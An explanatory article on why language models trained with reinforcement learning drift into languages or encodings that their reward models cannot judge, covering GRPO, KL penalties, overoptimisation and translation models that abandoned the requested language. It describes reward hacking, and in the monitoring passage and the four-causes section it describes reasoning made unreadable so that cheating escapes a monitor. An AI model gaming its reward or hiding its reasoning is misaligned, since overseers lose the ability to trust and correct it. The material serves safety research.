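# Language Models That Drift into Languages or Encodings Their Reward Model Cannot Judge

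## Background: training a language model against an evaluator

Developers commonly finish a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes outputs, an evaluator scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Here, "evaluator" means anything whose score or verdict on an output is used, from a large neural network to a few lines of code that check an answer. Evaluators do not judge every kind of text equally well. One that learned mostly from English may score Kazakh unreliably and be unable to interpret a cipher. This raises the question of whether training pushes the model toward text the evaluator cannot judge. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple case from translation, in which a model writes Korean when it should have written Chinese, and two standard quality metrics score the Korean above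 a Chinese attempt.

### The model and what scores it

The language model under training is the *policy*. Given a prompt x, it generates an output y one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which gives every possible output a probability π(y | x). A model asked to write in Chinese therefore has some probability, perhaps a tiny one, of answering in Korean, and training shifts such probabilities.

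Training shifts the model toward outputs with higher *reward*, a number attached to each output. A player in a game may collect reward after each move, but language-model training usually gives one reward for the whole response (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*), so the number doesn't show which part of the response earned it.

Where quality is a matter of taste, the number often comes from a *reward model*, a network that learned to score text from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The network then learns scores r such that

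P(people prefer a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_b − r_a))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, and Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. So if every comparison used to train a multilingual reward model is between two Korean answers or two English answers, the data determine the order within each language but not how high Korean scores are relative to English scores.

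A *prompted judge* does similar work without special training. It is a general language model that receives instructions, the user's prompt and one or more answers, and returns a grade or a preference. Papers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". For example, *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) gave four such judges a rubric in each of 23 languages and had them rate answers from 1 to 5.

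Mathematics and programming allow a cruder reward, the *answer-only reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Papers call this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In Lambert's example, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The model puts its answer in a marked box, and a short program extracts the number and compares it with the correct answer, 77. For code, the program runs the model's function on known inputs and checks the results.

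Before giving its boxed answer, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*, which can run to thousands of tokens. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, treat an output as a pair, a chain of thought z and an answer y, with a reward that depends on y alone. Two outputs that end in 77 therefore earn the same reward, even if the working is in English in one and in a mixture of English and Chinese in the other. This differs from the failure of a reward model that misjudges Korean text, because the answer checker does not receive the working as input.

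People still have reason to read the chain of thought, because it can reveal misbehaviour. A *monitor* is a model or rule that checks outputs or reasoning for signs of it. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data often say so explicitly in the chain of thought. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) lists illegible or encoded reasoning among the main ways monitoring can fail. Readable reasoning is not sufficient for detection, however. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that a model can do well on every measure of the quality of its reasoning text and still evade a monitor, since detection also depends on the monitor's capability. A monitor is therefore another evaluator with strengths and gaps, though developers often keep its verdict out of the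 reward.

### One step of GRPO

Several algorithms turn scores into changes in the model. The one that recurs most in work on reasoning and translation is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt, the procedure samples a group of outputs from the current policy: 64 of them in DeepSeekMath, 8 in the translation experiments of Liu and colleagues. The evaluator scores each output. The procedure subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each output its *advantage*:

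Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where rᵢ is the reward of output i and n is the size of the group. An update to the model's weights then makes outputs with a positive advantage likelier and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, with a push that grows with the size of the advantage.

Suppose a model produces four translations of one sentence, and the evaluator scores them 87, 81, 79 and 73 out of 100. The mean is 80. The squared differences from the mean are 49, 1, 1 and 49, which average 25, so the standard deviation is 5.

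| Output | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87 | 7 | 1.4 | much likelier |
| B | 81 | 1 | 0.2 | slightly likelier |
| C | 79 | −1 | −0.2 | slightly less likely |
| D | 73 | −7 | −1.4 | much less likely |

The calculation uses only the four scores. If output A is in Korean and the other three are in Chinese, as the prompt specified, the update makes Korean more likely. When the evaluator scores only the finished text, every token in an output receives the same advantage, so the token that began the Korean sentence gets as much credit as the tokens that made it a good sentence.

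Dividing by the standard deviation can make an evaluator's slight preference affect training as much as a large difference in quality, provided that nothing bigger varies within the group. For example, scores of 80.7, 80.1, 79.9 and 79.3 yield exactly the advantages in the table. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which the scores hardly vary. If all the scores are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Under an answer-only reward, this happens whenever all four outputs are right or all four are wrong. If one is right and three are wrong, the right one gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training then also makes anything else that set the right output apart more likely, including its language if that differed.

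GRPO also limits the size of each step through clipping. In the runs of Liu and colleagues, once an update has raised a good output's probability to 20 per cent above its value when the model sampled it, the reward term stops raising it further. This limit resets with each new batch of samples, so clipping slows a change in behaviour but doesn't limit how far the behaviour can eventually move.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

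A second restraint does concern where the model ends up. Training can go on past the point where a higher score still means better output, which is *overoptimisation*, and Lambert lists "switching languages" among its visible signs, next to repeated text and an excess of special characters. The usual precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning and to charge the policy for moving away from it. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the frozen copy and β for the price. Training then aims to maximise

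average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over outputs y drawn from π

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and it grows large when the policy often produces outputs that the starting model would almost never produce. GRPO puts this term in the training objective beside the advantages, whereas older methods subtract it from the reward. DeepSeekMath set the term's weight, β, to 0.04, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.01.

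The divergence penalty should discourage a private code more strongly than a switch between languages that the model already writes fluently. If a starting model answers a request for Chinese in Korean once in a thousand times, and the trained policy does so nearly always, the choice of language alone adds about log(1000), or 6.9, to the divergence. At a β of 0.01, the penalty is then about 0.07, which is small compared with advantages of 1.4 and −1.4. The rest of the Korean sentence may add little, because the starting model would probably also have continued in Korean once it had begun. With an invented code, nearly every token would be improbable under the starting model, so the penalty would grow with each one.

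Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert lists Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 as examples and gives three reasons: training runs had grown longer, answer checkers seemed less open to overoptimisation than reward models, and removing the penalty lets the policy explore more widely.

### Languages, scripts and encodings

"A change of language" can mean several things, and an evaluator may handle one but fail on another. The phrase "good morning" can illustrate the differences.

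A *language* has its own vocabulary and grammar. "Good morning" in Spanish is "buenos días". A *script* is a set of written characters, and one language can have more than one. Serbian speakers write "good morning" as "dobro jutro" in the Latin alphabet and "добро јутро" in the Cyrillic. *Transliteration* puts words into a script that their language does not ordinarily use, as when someone with an English keyboard types the Russian "доброе утро" as "dobroye utro". *Code-switching* is a change of language within one text, for instance "Buenos días, everyone". Bilingual people do this all the time, so Sullivan and Koller doubt how far a model's mixing of languages should count as *language drift*, their term for movement away from ordinary human usage. An *encoding* rewrites the characters by a rule without changing the underlying language. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet turns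 "good morning" into "hppe npsojoh", and anyone who knows the rule can reverse it. A model could also hide meaning without such a rule, by using ordinary English words in senses of its own.

### Why an evaluator's competence varies

Training data is the most obvious cause. Neural evaluators are usually built from general language models, whose web training text is spread very unevenly across languages. *mR3* (2025) reports that existing reward models do worse in other languages than in English and that few researchers have built multilingual ones. Judges that assess images as well as text show a similar pattern. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), most of them did worst in Kazakh, the low-resource language in the test, and tended to do best in English. Training on many languages does not fully solve the problem, however. MetricX, one of the two metrics that preferred the Korean sentence, builds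 on a model whose training text covered 101 languages, and Liu and colleagues give that as a reason to trust it on less common ones. Their own example suggests a limit to that trust, because a metric can process Korean well and still fail to detect that the request was for Chinese.

Tokenisation adds to the unevenness. A model receives text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which developers typically build from character sequences that are frequent in their data. A common English word is often a single piece, while a word in a less common language or script may break into many fragments that each carry little meaning. *Lost in Translation* names this as a likely contributor to the differences among languages, though it did not isolate the effect. Transliterated and encoded text should fragment in the same way, even when the underlying language is familiar. For example, "good morning" is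 two very common words, but shifting each letter forward by one gives "hppe npsojoh", which should break into fragments.

A reward model learns from comparisons made by human raters, who can compare only text they can read. A developer who hires English-speaking raters gets detailed evidence about what makes an English answer good but hardly any about Kazakh answers. Developers are also unlikely to have paid raters to rank answers written in a letter-shift cipher. The reward model's scores for such text are therefore extrapolations. Text that mixes languages is difficult even for tools that only identify the language. When Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English, a standard language identifier labelled 44 per cent of the prompts as English.

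An evaluator can give high scores to text that it handles badly, so training may not steer the model away from that text. Zhou and colleagues gave the same content in 23 languages to four reward models and compared the average scores with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with smaller shares tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew were near the top, and English was last.

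## How a reward can favour a change of language

Whether an evaluator that overrates Korean leads a model to write in Korean depends on how much it overrates Korean, how often the model already writes it, and how strongly training penalises departures from the starting model. A short formula relates these quantities when the training objective is average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

### The odds formula

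Suppose training has reached the policy that maximises this objective. Moving a sliver of probability from one output to another can then bring no further gain, so the quantity

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

must be equal for all outputs y to a given prompt x. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this condition with a Lagrange multiplier. Solving it for the policy gives

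π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The expression is the same for a reward model and for an answer checker, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, since only the source of r differs.

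Now sort the outputs by language. Assume that the model writes equally well in two languages, and that the evaluator gives one of them g points more for work of equal quality. This g is the *score gap*. Quality contributes the same factor to both languages and cancels, which leaves

new odds = old odds × exp( g / β )

where the odds are the probability of the favoured language divided by the probability of the other. A language that the starting model uses in 1 per cent of outputs has odds of 1 to 99. With a gap of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, so the odds become 148 to 99 and the language takes 60 per cent of outputs.

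| Starting share | Score gap | β | Multiplier | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 60% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1% |
| one in a million | 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| one in a million | 0.5 | 0.05 | 22,026 | 2.2% |

The formula depends only on the ratio of the gap to β, so halving β has the same effect as doubling the evaluator's error. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. A gap of 0.5 is large if scores run from 0 to 1 and small if they run from 0 to 100.

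### Familiar languages and invented codes

A form with starting probability p reaches even odds when the ratio g/β equals log((1 − p)/p). This ratio is 4.6 for a language that starts at 1 per cent and 13.8 for an encoding that starts at one in a million. An invented code usually needs a much higher ratio, because its starting probability shrinks with every symbol. Even if the starting model gave each symbol a generous one-in-ten chance, a 30-symbol message would have a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and need a ratio of 69. With a gap g of 0.5, β would have to be below about 0.007.

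The formula leaves out the effect of sampling, which matters because training can reinforce only what the policy produces. A language with a 1 per cent chance of appearing in each output will appear in about 8 per cent of groups of 8 outputs and 47 per cent of groups of 64. An encoding with a one-in-a-million chance will appear in roughly one in 15,600 groups of 64. If the starting probability is exactly zero, no reward can raise it. Both the formula and sampling therefore make a familiar second language a more likely outcome than a code, though a code could still develop in stages. A policy might first drop articles, then abbreviate words, then shorten the abbreviations, with each step fairly probable under the current policy.

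A weak penalty and a long run both make a change of language easier. Lowering the penalty weight β moves the endpoint described by the formula further from the starting model. Longer training brings the policy closer to that endpoint, while a short run may stop well before it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the limiting case for rewards of 0 or 1, where, if β is small enough, any advantage in the rate of valid outputs outweighs any difference in closeness to the starting model.

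The third row of the table also depends on the penalty. With no gap and no penalty, every division between the two languages earns the same average reward, so nothing in the objective keeps the minority language at 1 per cent. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective of maximising expected reward itself causes policies to collapse onto a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only counteracts this.

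### When languages compete within a group

GRPO scores each output against others for the same prompt, so a bonus for a language matters only if the group contains more than one language. For example, a group might contain four translations with true quality 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, scored by an evaluator that adds 0.5 to anything in Korean.

| Output | True quality | Advantage, no output in Korean | Advantage, all four in Korean | Advantage, only D in Korean |
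|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −1.18 |
| D | 0.4 | −1.34 | −1.34 | 1.52 |

If all four are in Korean, the bonus raises the mean by 0.5 and cancels when the mean is subtracted. If only D is in Korean, it gets the largest advantage despite being the worst translation. A constant added to the reward of every output for a prompt also cancels in the closed form, because Z(x) absorbs it.

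Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, note that the advantages also stay the same when every score in the group is multiplied by a positive constant. An evaluator therefore does no harm within an all-Korean group if it squeezes the scores into a narrow band but keeps them in the right order. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, use this cancellation when they score answers on a random part of a checklist. They use the same part for all answers to a prompt so that the choice of divisor does not affect the advantages.

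Errors in how a judge ranks answers do not cancel. A judge that ranks Kazakh answers almost at random will add noise to training even if every answer is in Kazakh. Such errors seem likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) cites a cross-language consistency of only about 0.3 for prompted judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

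So even if a reward model scores Hindi above English on average, training will not necessarily push English conversations into Hindi. The policy must first answer the same English prompt sometimes in English and sometimes in Hindi. Once it does, the bonus favours the Hindi answers until they fill the groups, and then it cancels again. By then the policy produces too little English for training to reinforce, so a developer who removed the bonus this late might see no return to English.

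Standard GRPO also departs from the odds formula, which makes small reward gaps more dangerous. Vojnovic and Yun worked out where training settles when a question has two possible answers with fixed rewards. In very large groups, the better-scoring answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At a β of 0.1 that is 99 per cent, however small the gap and however rare the answer was at the start, provided its starting probability was above zero. For groups of two the bound is 1 − β, or 90 per cent.

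Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. The rarity of the new form matters little because of how the penalty works. GRPO estimates the KL divergence from samples, and Vojnovic and Yun show that the gradient of this estimate matches that of the divergence taken in the opposite direction, KL(π₀ ‖ π). This divergence grows as the policy stops producing what the starting model used to write, but it hardly depends on how unlikely the replacement was under the starting model. Raising a form to 99 per cent of outputs gives a divergence of 4.5 if it began at 1 per cent and 4.6 if it began at one in a million. Under KL(π ‖ π₀), the values are 4.5 and 13.6.

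In standard GRPO, sampling may therefore do more than the penalty to prevent invented codes. However, the two-answer case is simplified: it ignores clipping and differences in quality within a language. In a real group, those differences increase the standard deviation, so the size of the gap matters again. Without division by the standard deviation, and with the penalty corrected to KL(π ‖ π₀), GRPO again follows an exponential rule like the one used for the percentages in the first table. For standard GRPO, those percentages indicate the likely direction of change but don't predict its size.

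### RL's Razor: the pull towards the starting model

Many developers drop the penalty, yet their models do not drift completely away from the starting model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning itself tends to find a policy close to the starting model among those that solve a new task, because it learns by reweighting outputs that the model already produces.

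Shenfeld and colleagues start from a reward of 0 or 1. If we sample from the policy and keep only the successes, the resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the policy of any distribution that always succeeds. They then prove that repeated policy-gradient steps converge to the successful policy nearest the starting model. The proof assumes a finite set of outputs, a convex family of policies (one that contains every blend of any two of its policies), and some regularity conditions.

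The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Its scores on unrelated benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers, reached similar skill but weakened older abilities. In a comparison of four training methods on the chemistry questions, those that sampled from the current policy stayed closer to the starting model, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers, so the sampling seems to be what limits the change.

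The theorem predicts modest shifts in language. Suppose a model reasons in Chinese in 1 per cent of its attempts at a problem and in English in the rest, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time in Chinese and 30 per cent in English. Every 100 attempts then yield, on average, 0.6 successes in Chinese and 29.7 in English. If only the successes are kept, the share in Chinese doubles to about 2 per cent, because its success rate is twice that of English.

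There are two reasons not to rely on this figure. First, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that a real network often can't represent the ideal policy, which would remove only the starting model's failures and keep all its variety. Concentrating on a few valid outputs is much easier to learn, and the optimiser tends to do this when β is small. If a network can't learn to fix its English errors one by one, switching entirely to Chinese might be easier. Second, with graded rewards, an evaluator might score every Korean answer above every Chinese one. Then no policy with the highest reward writes Chinese, and a preference for solutions close to the starting model can only select among Korean ones.

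The experiments also leave the question open. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming, and a model could change the language it reasons in without lowering its score on any of them. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that the behaviour of the largest models is still unknown.

### How far a score can be pushed

The odds formula treats the score gap as fixed, but in practice the gap can widen as the policy moves into text that the evaluator never learned to judge. Research on overoptimisation examines this broader problem.

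The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised a policy against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed

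R(d) = d · (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

where a governs the early gain and b the later loss. Bigger reward models had a smaller b.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. Well-behaved random error in the scores would slow the improvement but not reverse it. Text in a language that human raters never compared is clearly outside that range, although these experiments did not vary language. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance, which is a bad sign for any language with only a few hundred.

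In their runs, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. The large model's score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the value of β, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. They also caution that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. A language switch is one such change. Raising the share of responses in the new language from 1 per cent to 99 per cent produces a divergence of 4.5 nats, compared with 5.9 for picking the best of 1,000 samples, a common way to use a reward model without training. A policy can therefore switch languages almost entirely while its KL divergence looks ordinary.

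Later work has found the same curve in other settings. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, observed it in methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate test set. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. Sonnet's score then slipped from its peak of 31 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell by about 22 points. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose, so Yang and colleagues treat scores moving in opposite directions, rather than the size of the gap between them, as the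 sign of trouble.

The damage can also come early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO dropped from 50 to 33 per cent accuracy on 84 held-out examples between steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. The KL divergence at step 45 was about 0.007. The exact accuracy figures are uncertain with so few examples, but on a larger set of 320, the fully trained model got 141 questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of the original's errors.

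How much divergence is safe depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that training may spend. Past the point where K reaches log M, further divergence buys nothing and risks overoptimisation. To double the safe budget, a developer must therefore square the number of comparisons. The prediction fitted well in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Those tests selected and reweighted existing samples, partly with the same exponential rule that underlies the odds formula, and did not train a policy. For a multilingual reward model, the total M is probably too generous a figure. A million English comparisons may support only a small budget for movement into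 Kazakh.

None of this makes a decline inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy can be wrong by a constant and still rank every output correctly, and that an imperfect proxy may produce steady improvement, immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. The result depends on whether the proxy's errors favour outputs that the policy can reach.

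### Four causes of the same shift

Four causes, including a biased evaluator, can make a model change language during training. They can produce the same transcript but require different remedies.

The evaluator may overrate the form of a response, which is the score gap in its plain sense. This need not involve language. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. In some cases from translation, the favoured form is a whole language.

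A different language or encoding may help the model solve the task. A model might reason more accurately in Chinese, or fit more steps into a limited space. An answer checker rewards correct answers regardless of language, but outputs in the more useful language are correct more often and therefore receive more reward.

The reward may not depend on the form of an answer, including its language, so the form can drift. If the only correct answer in a group happens to be in a particular language, training makes that language more likely, and without a penalty, little reverses the change.

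A change of language or encoding may also hide something that would be penalised. Suppose a monitor deducts points for cheating but can detect it only in readable English. Cheating in an unreadable form then scores higher than cheating in English, while honest work gains nothing from being unreadable. The model does not need to plan this, since selection among outputs is enough to produce it. Gao and colleagues did not examine deliberate manipulation of the reward model in 2022 because they considered it beyond the systems they studied.

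| Cause | Rewrite the same content in the ordinary form | Train the model to keep to the ordinary form | Where the shift appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator overrates the form | Score falls, though competent readers see no loss | True quality holds or improves | Wherever both forms compete for one prompt |
| Form helps solve the task | Score stays the same if the answer does | Task success falls | On tasks where the form helps, even if the checker ignores the reasoning |
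| Nothing scores the form | Score stays the same | Task success stays the same | In different directions in different runs |
| Form hides something | Score falls because the evaluator now detects the offence | Honest success holds, and gains from cheating shrink | Mainly while the penalty is in the reward, and where cheating pays |

Most real runs will not fit these predictions so neatly. One cause can follow another, as when a language spreads by accident until it appears in enough groups for an evaluator's bias to start reinforcing it. Repeated runs from one starting model may also drift in the same direction if that model already had a tendency to do so. A lower score after rewriting could mean either that the evaluator overrates the original form or that the form conceals cheating, so someone has to check the rewritten text for cheating. A stronger second judge can do this only if it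 can interpret the original form.

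## Translation models that left the requested language

Translation offers the most direct evidence that a reward can move a model into another language. Every prompt specifies the target language, so researchers can use a language detector to count outputs in the wrong language instead of inferring them from a fall in quality. Two groups trained models on learned quality scores, found that the models drifted out of the requested language, and then fixed the reward. In both cases, the scorers could probably interpret the unwanted languages, but their input didn't specify which language the prompt had requested.

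### Scoring a translation without a reference

The older way to score a translation is to compare it with a *reference*, a translation written by a person. BLEU, the best-known measure of this kind, counts the short word sequences that the two share. References are expensive, and many language pairs have hardly any. *Quality estimation* scores a translation using only the source sentence and the translation itself.

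Developers build such scorers by fine-tuning a multilingual language model on human ratings of past machine translations. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a scorer trained on two kinds of rating. One was an overall score from 0 to 100, available for nearly 50 language pairs. The other was a count of errors weighted by severity, from 0 for a flawless translation to 25, which professional annotators had produced for only a few pairs. The scorer can rate a translation with or without a reference translation to compare it to. Using a scorer like this as the reward, a developer can train a translation model on text in one language, without any translations of that text.

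### Keeping the best of eight

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of what can go wrong. They tried three quality-estimation scorers (COMET-QE-DA, COMET-QE-MQM and UniTE-MUP) on the general language model Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and the dedicated translation model NLLB-200 (1.3 billion). They trained each model on four translation directions at once. The high-resource runs paired English with Chinese and German. The low-resource runs paired Ukrainian with English and Czech, and started with a tenth as much translated text.

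The training loop was simpler than GRPO. In each round, the model translated each of 1,024 sentences eight times, the scorer picked the best translation of each sentence, and the model trained on those translations. Llama 2 trained for 10 rounds and NLLB-200 for 20. The loop did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

One Chinese heading shows the weakness. A correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", got 2.84 from COMET-QE-DA. A version that went on to invent five pieces of advice about responsible drinking got 5.60, and a German translation got 4.58. GRPO would also have gone wrong here. The three scores have a mean of 4.34 and a standard deviation of 1.14, which gives these advantages:

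| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct English | 2.84 | −1.32 |
| English with invented advice | 5.60 | 1.11 |
| German | 4.58 | 0.21 |

The only acceptable translation is also the only one that the update would make less likely.

According to He and colleagues, such misjudgements were rare. Off-target outputs could stay uncommon through the early and middle rounds and then surge, a pattern that repeated selection can produce. If one in 1,000 samples is off-target and always beats the correct ones, off-target outputs win about 0.8 per cent of the groups of eight. If the model learned to reproduce its training examples perfectly, that share would rise to 6, 40 and 98 per cent in the next three rounds. Real fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way each round, and off-target outputs don't always win, so the rise would take longer. Still, a developer who checked the outputs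 halfway through could easily find nothing wrong.

The worst damage came when NLLB-200 trained on the low-resource pairs. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, quality fell by 18 points on BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the output with a reference. With UniTE-MUP it fell by 20, from 59.4 to 39.4. When He and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found severe off-target errors. The BLEURT scores for the COMET-QE-DA run show where the collapse happened:

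| Direction | Before | Quality score only | Quality score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The penalty in the last column applies to any output that a detector places in the wrong language or whose length is out of proportion to the source. He and colleagues set it to minus infinity so that a penalized output can't beat an acceptable one when the loop keeps the best of eight. The penalty repaired both collapsed runs. On the high-resource pairs, however, NLLB-200 trained with UniTE-MUP ended slightly below its starting score even with the penalty, and He and colleagues suspect the cause is errors that neither check can detect.

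The starting model also mattered. Llama 2 gained 11 BLEURT points when trained on the same low-resource pairs with COMET-QE-DA and no penalty. Based on the odds formula, one possible explanation is that NLLB-200 produced off-target outputs more often before training. This is a guess, because He and colleagues don't compare the two models' starting rates.

### A score that leaves out the request

A translation model receives a source sentence s and a requested language ℓ. A quality-estimation score r(s, y) depends only on the source and the output y, so a German translation of s gets the same score whether the prompt asked for German, English or Swahili. The highest-scoring output for s is therefore the same for every requested language, and a policy that maximised only this score could ignore ℓ.

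In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) call CometKiwi, which scores translations against the source text alone, "inherently incapable of distinguishing output languages". They also tested the version of COMET that uses a reference translation. They scored one system's translations of the same English text into several languages against a Russian reference, as if Russian had been requested each time.

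| Output scored against a Russian reference | COMET score |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Fluent but unrelated Russian | 0.463 |
| Empty output | 0.316 |

A reference in the right language therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, especially when the languages are related. This would explain why COMET, which He and colleagues measured with references, rose by 2.4 points in the run that lost 18 BLEURT points.

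The table also suggests that COMET scores partly reflect a translation's meaning even when it is in the wrong language. The Ukrainian score alone would be weak evidence of this, because Ukrainian shares much of its vocabulary and script with Russian. But a faithful Chinese translation also scores above an irrelevant Russian sentence, and Chinese has little vocabulary and no script in common with Russian.

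A scorer can therefore fail in two ways. It may be unable to distinguish a good translation from a bad one in a language such as Kazakh, or it may evaluate translations in a language well but lack the information that the user wanted a different language. The German whisky heading is an example of the second failure, because it is a good translation into German.

A developer can distinguish the two by damaging the text, for example by deleting a clause from a German translation or reversing its meaning. A scorer that can judge German should then give a lower score, while one that can't will barely change its score. The remedies also differ. A language check supplies the missing information about the request, but it doesn't help a scorer that can't judge Kazakh when the user asked for Kazakh.

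MetricX-24 had little chance in training to learn that a translation can be in the wrong language. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues added artificial examples to its training data of bad translations that earlier versions tended to miss, including empty outputs, random words, fluent but unrelated sentences, omissions and missing punctuation. They drew the random words and unrelated sentences from the correct target language, and none of the examples was a good translation into the wrong language.

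The successor metric receives the names of the source and target languages. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) says they were added to help the metric recognise when untranslated text is appropriate and judge translation between dialects. With the names, the metric could in principle detect output in the wrong language, but it would probably still need to train on examples of that error before it penalised them reliably.

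### One language for almost every request

Liu and colleagues used reference-free MetricX-24 scores in a GRPO reward. They trained LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a model that translates among about 100 languages, on 250 sentences for each of 1,016 translation directions. Training on the quality score alone raised the share of test outputs in the wrong language from 7.67 to 92.43 per cent. The KL penalty was evidently too weak to prevent this.

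Liu and colleagues don't report which languages replaced the requested ones, but their overall rate of wrong-language output strongly suggests English. The test covers 14 sets of 101 directions, one set into and one set out of each of seven languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili). A model that answered every request in English would use the right language in all 101 directions into English, and in the one direction into English in each of the six sets out of the other languages. That makes 107 of 1,414, so the model would use the wrong language in 92.43 per cent of cases, which matches the published figure to two decimal places.

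The quality scores fit the same explanation. Liu and colleagues also scored the translations with xCOMET, a learned metric, and gave wrong-language outputs the lowest possible score. For translation into the seven languages, the model trained on the quality score alone scored 0.13, while the other models scored about 70. The 0.13 appears to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make it 13 out of 100. A model that scored 90 in one of the seven languages and 0 in the other six would average about 13.

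This is an inference from totals, which would look much the same if the model favoured another of the seven languages. English is the most likely, because the starting model translated into it best. The average output also shrank to 40 tokens, compared with 62 for the references, and English usually takes fewer tokens than most other languages. Liu and colleagues mention models that repeated the source sentence, but if this model had done so for every request, all of its outputs would have been in the wrong language.

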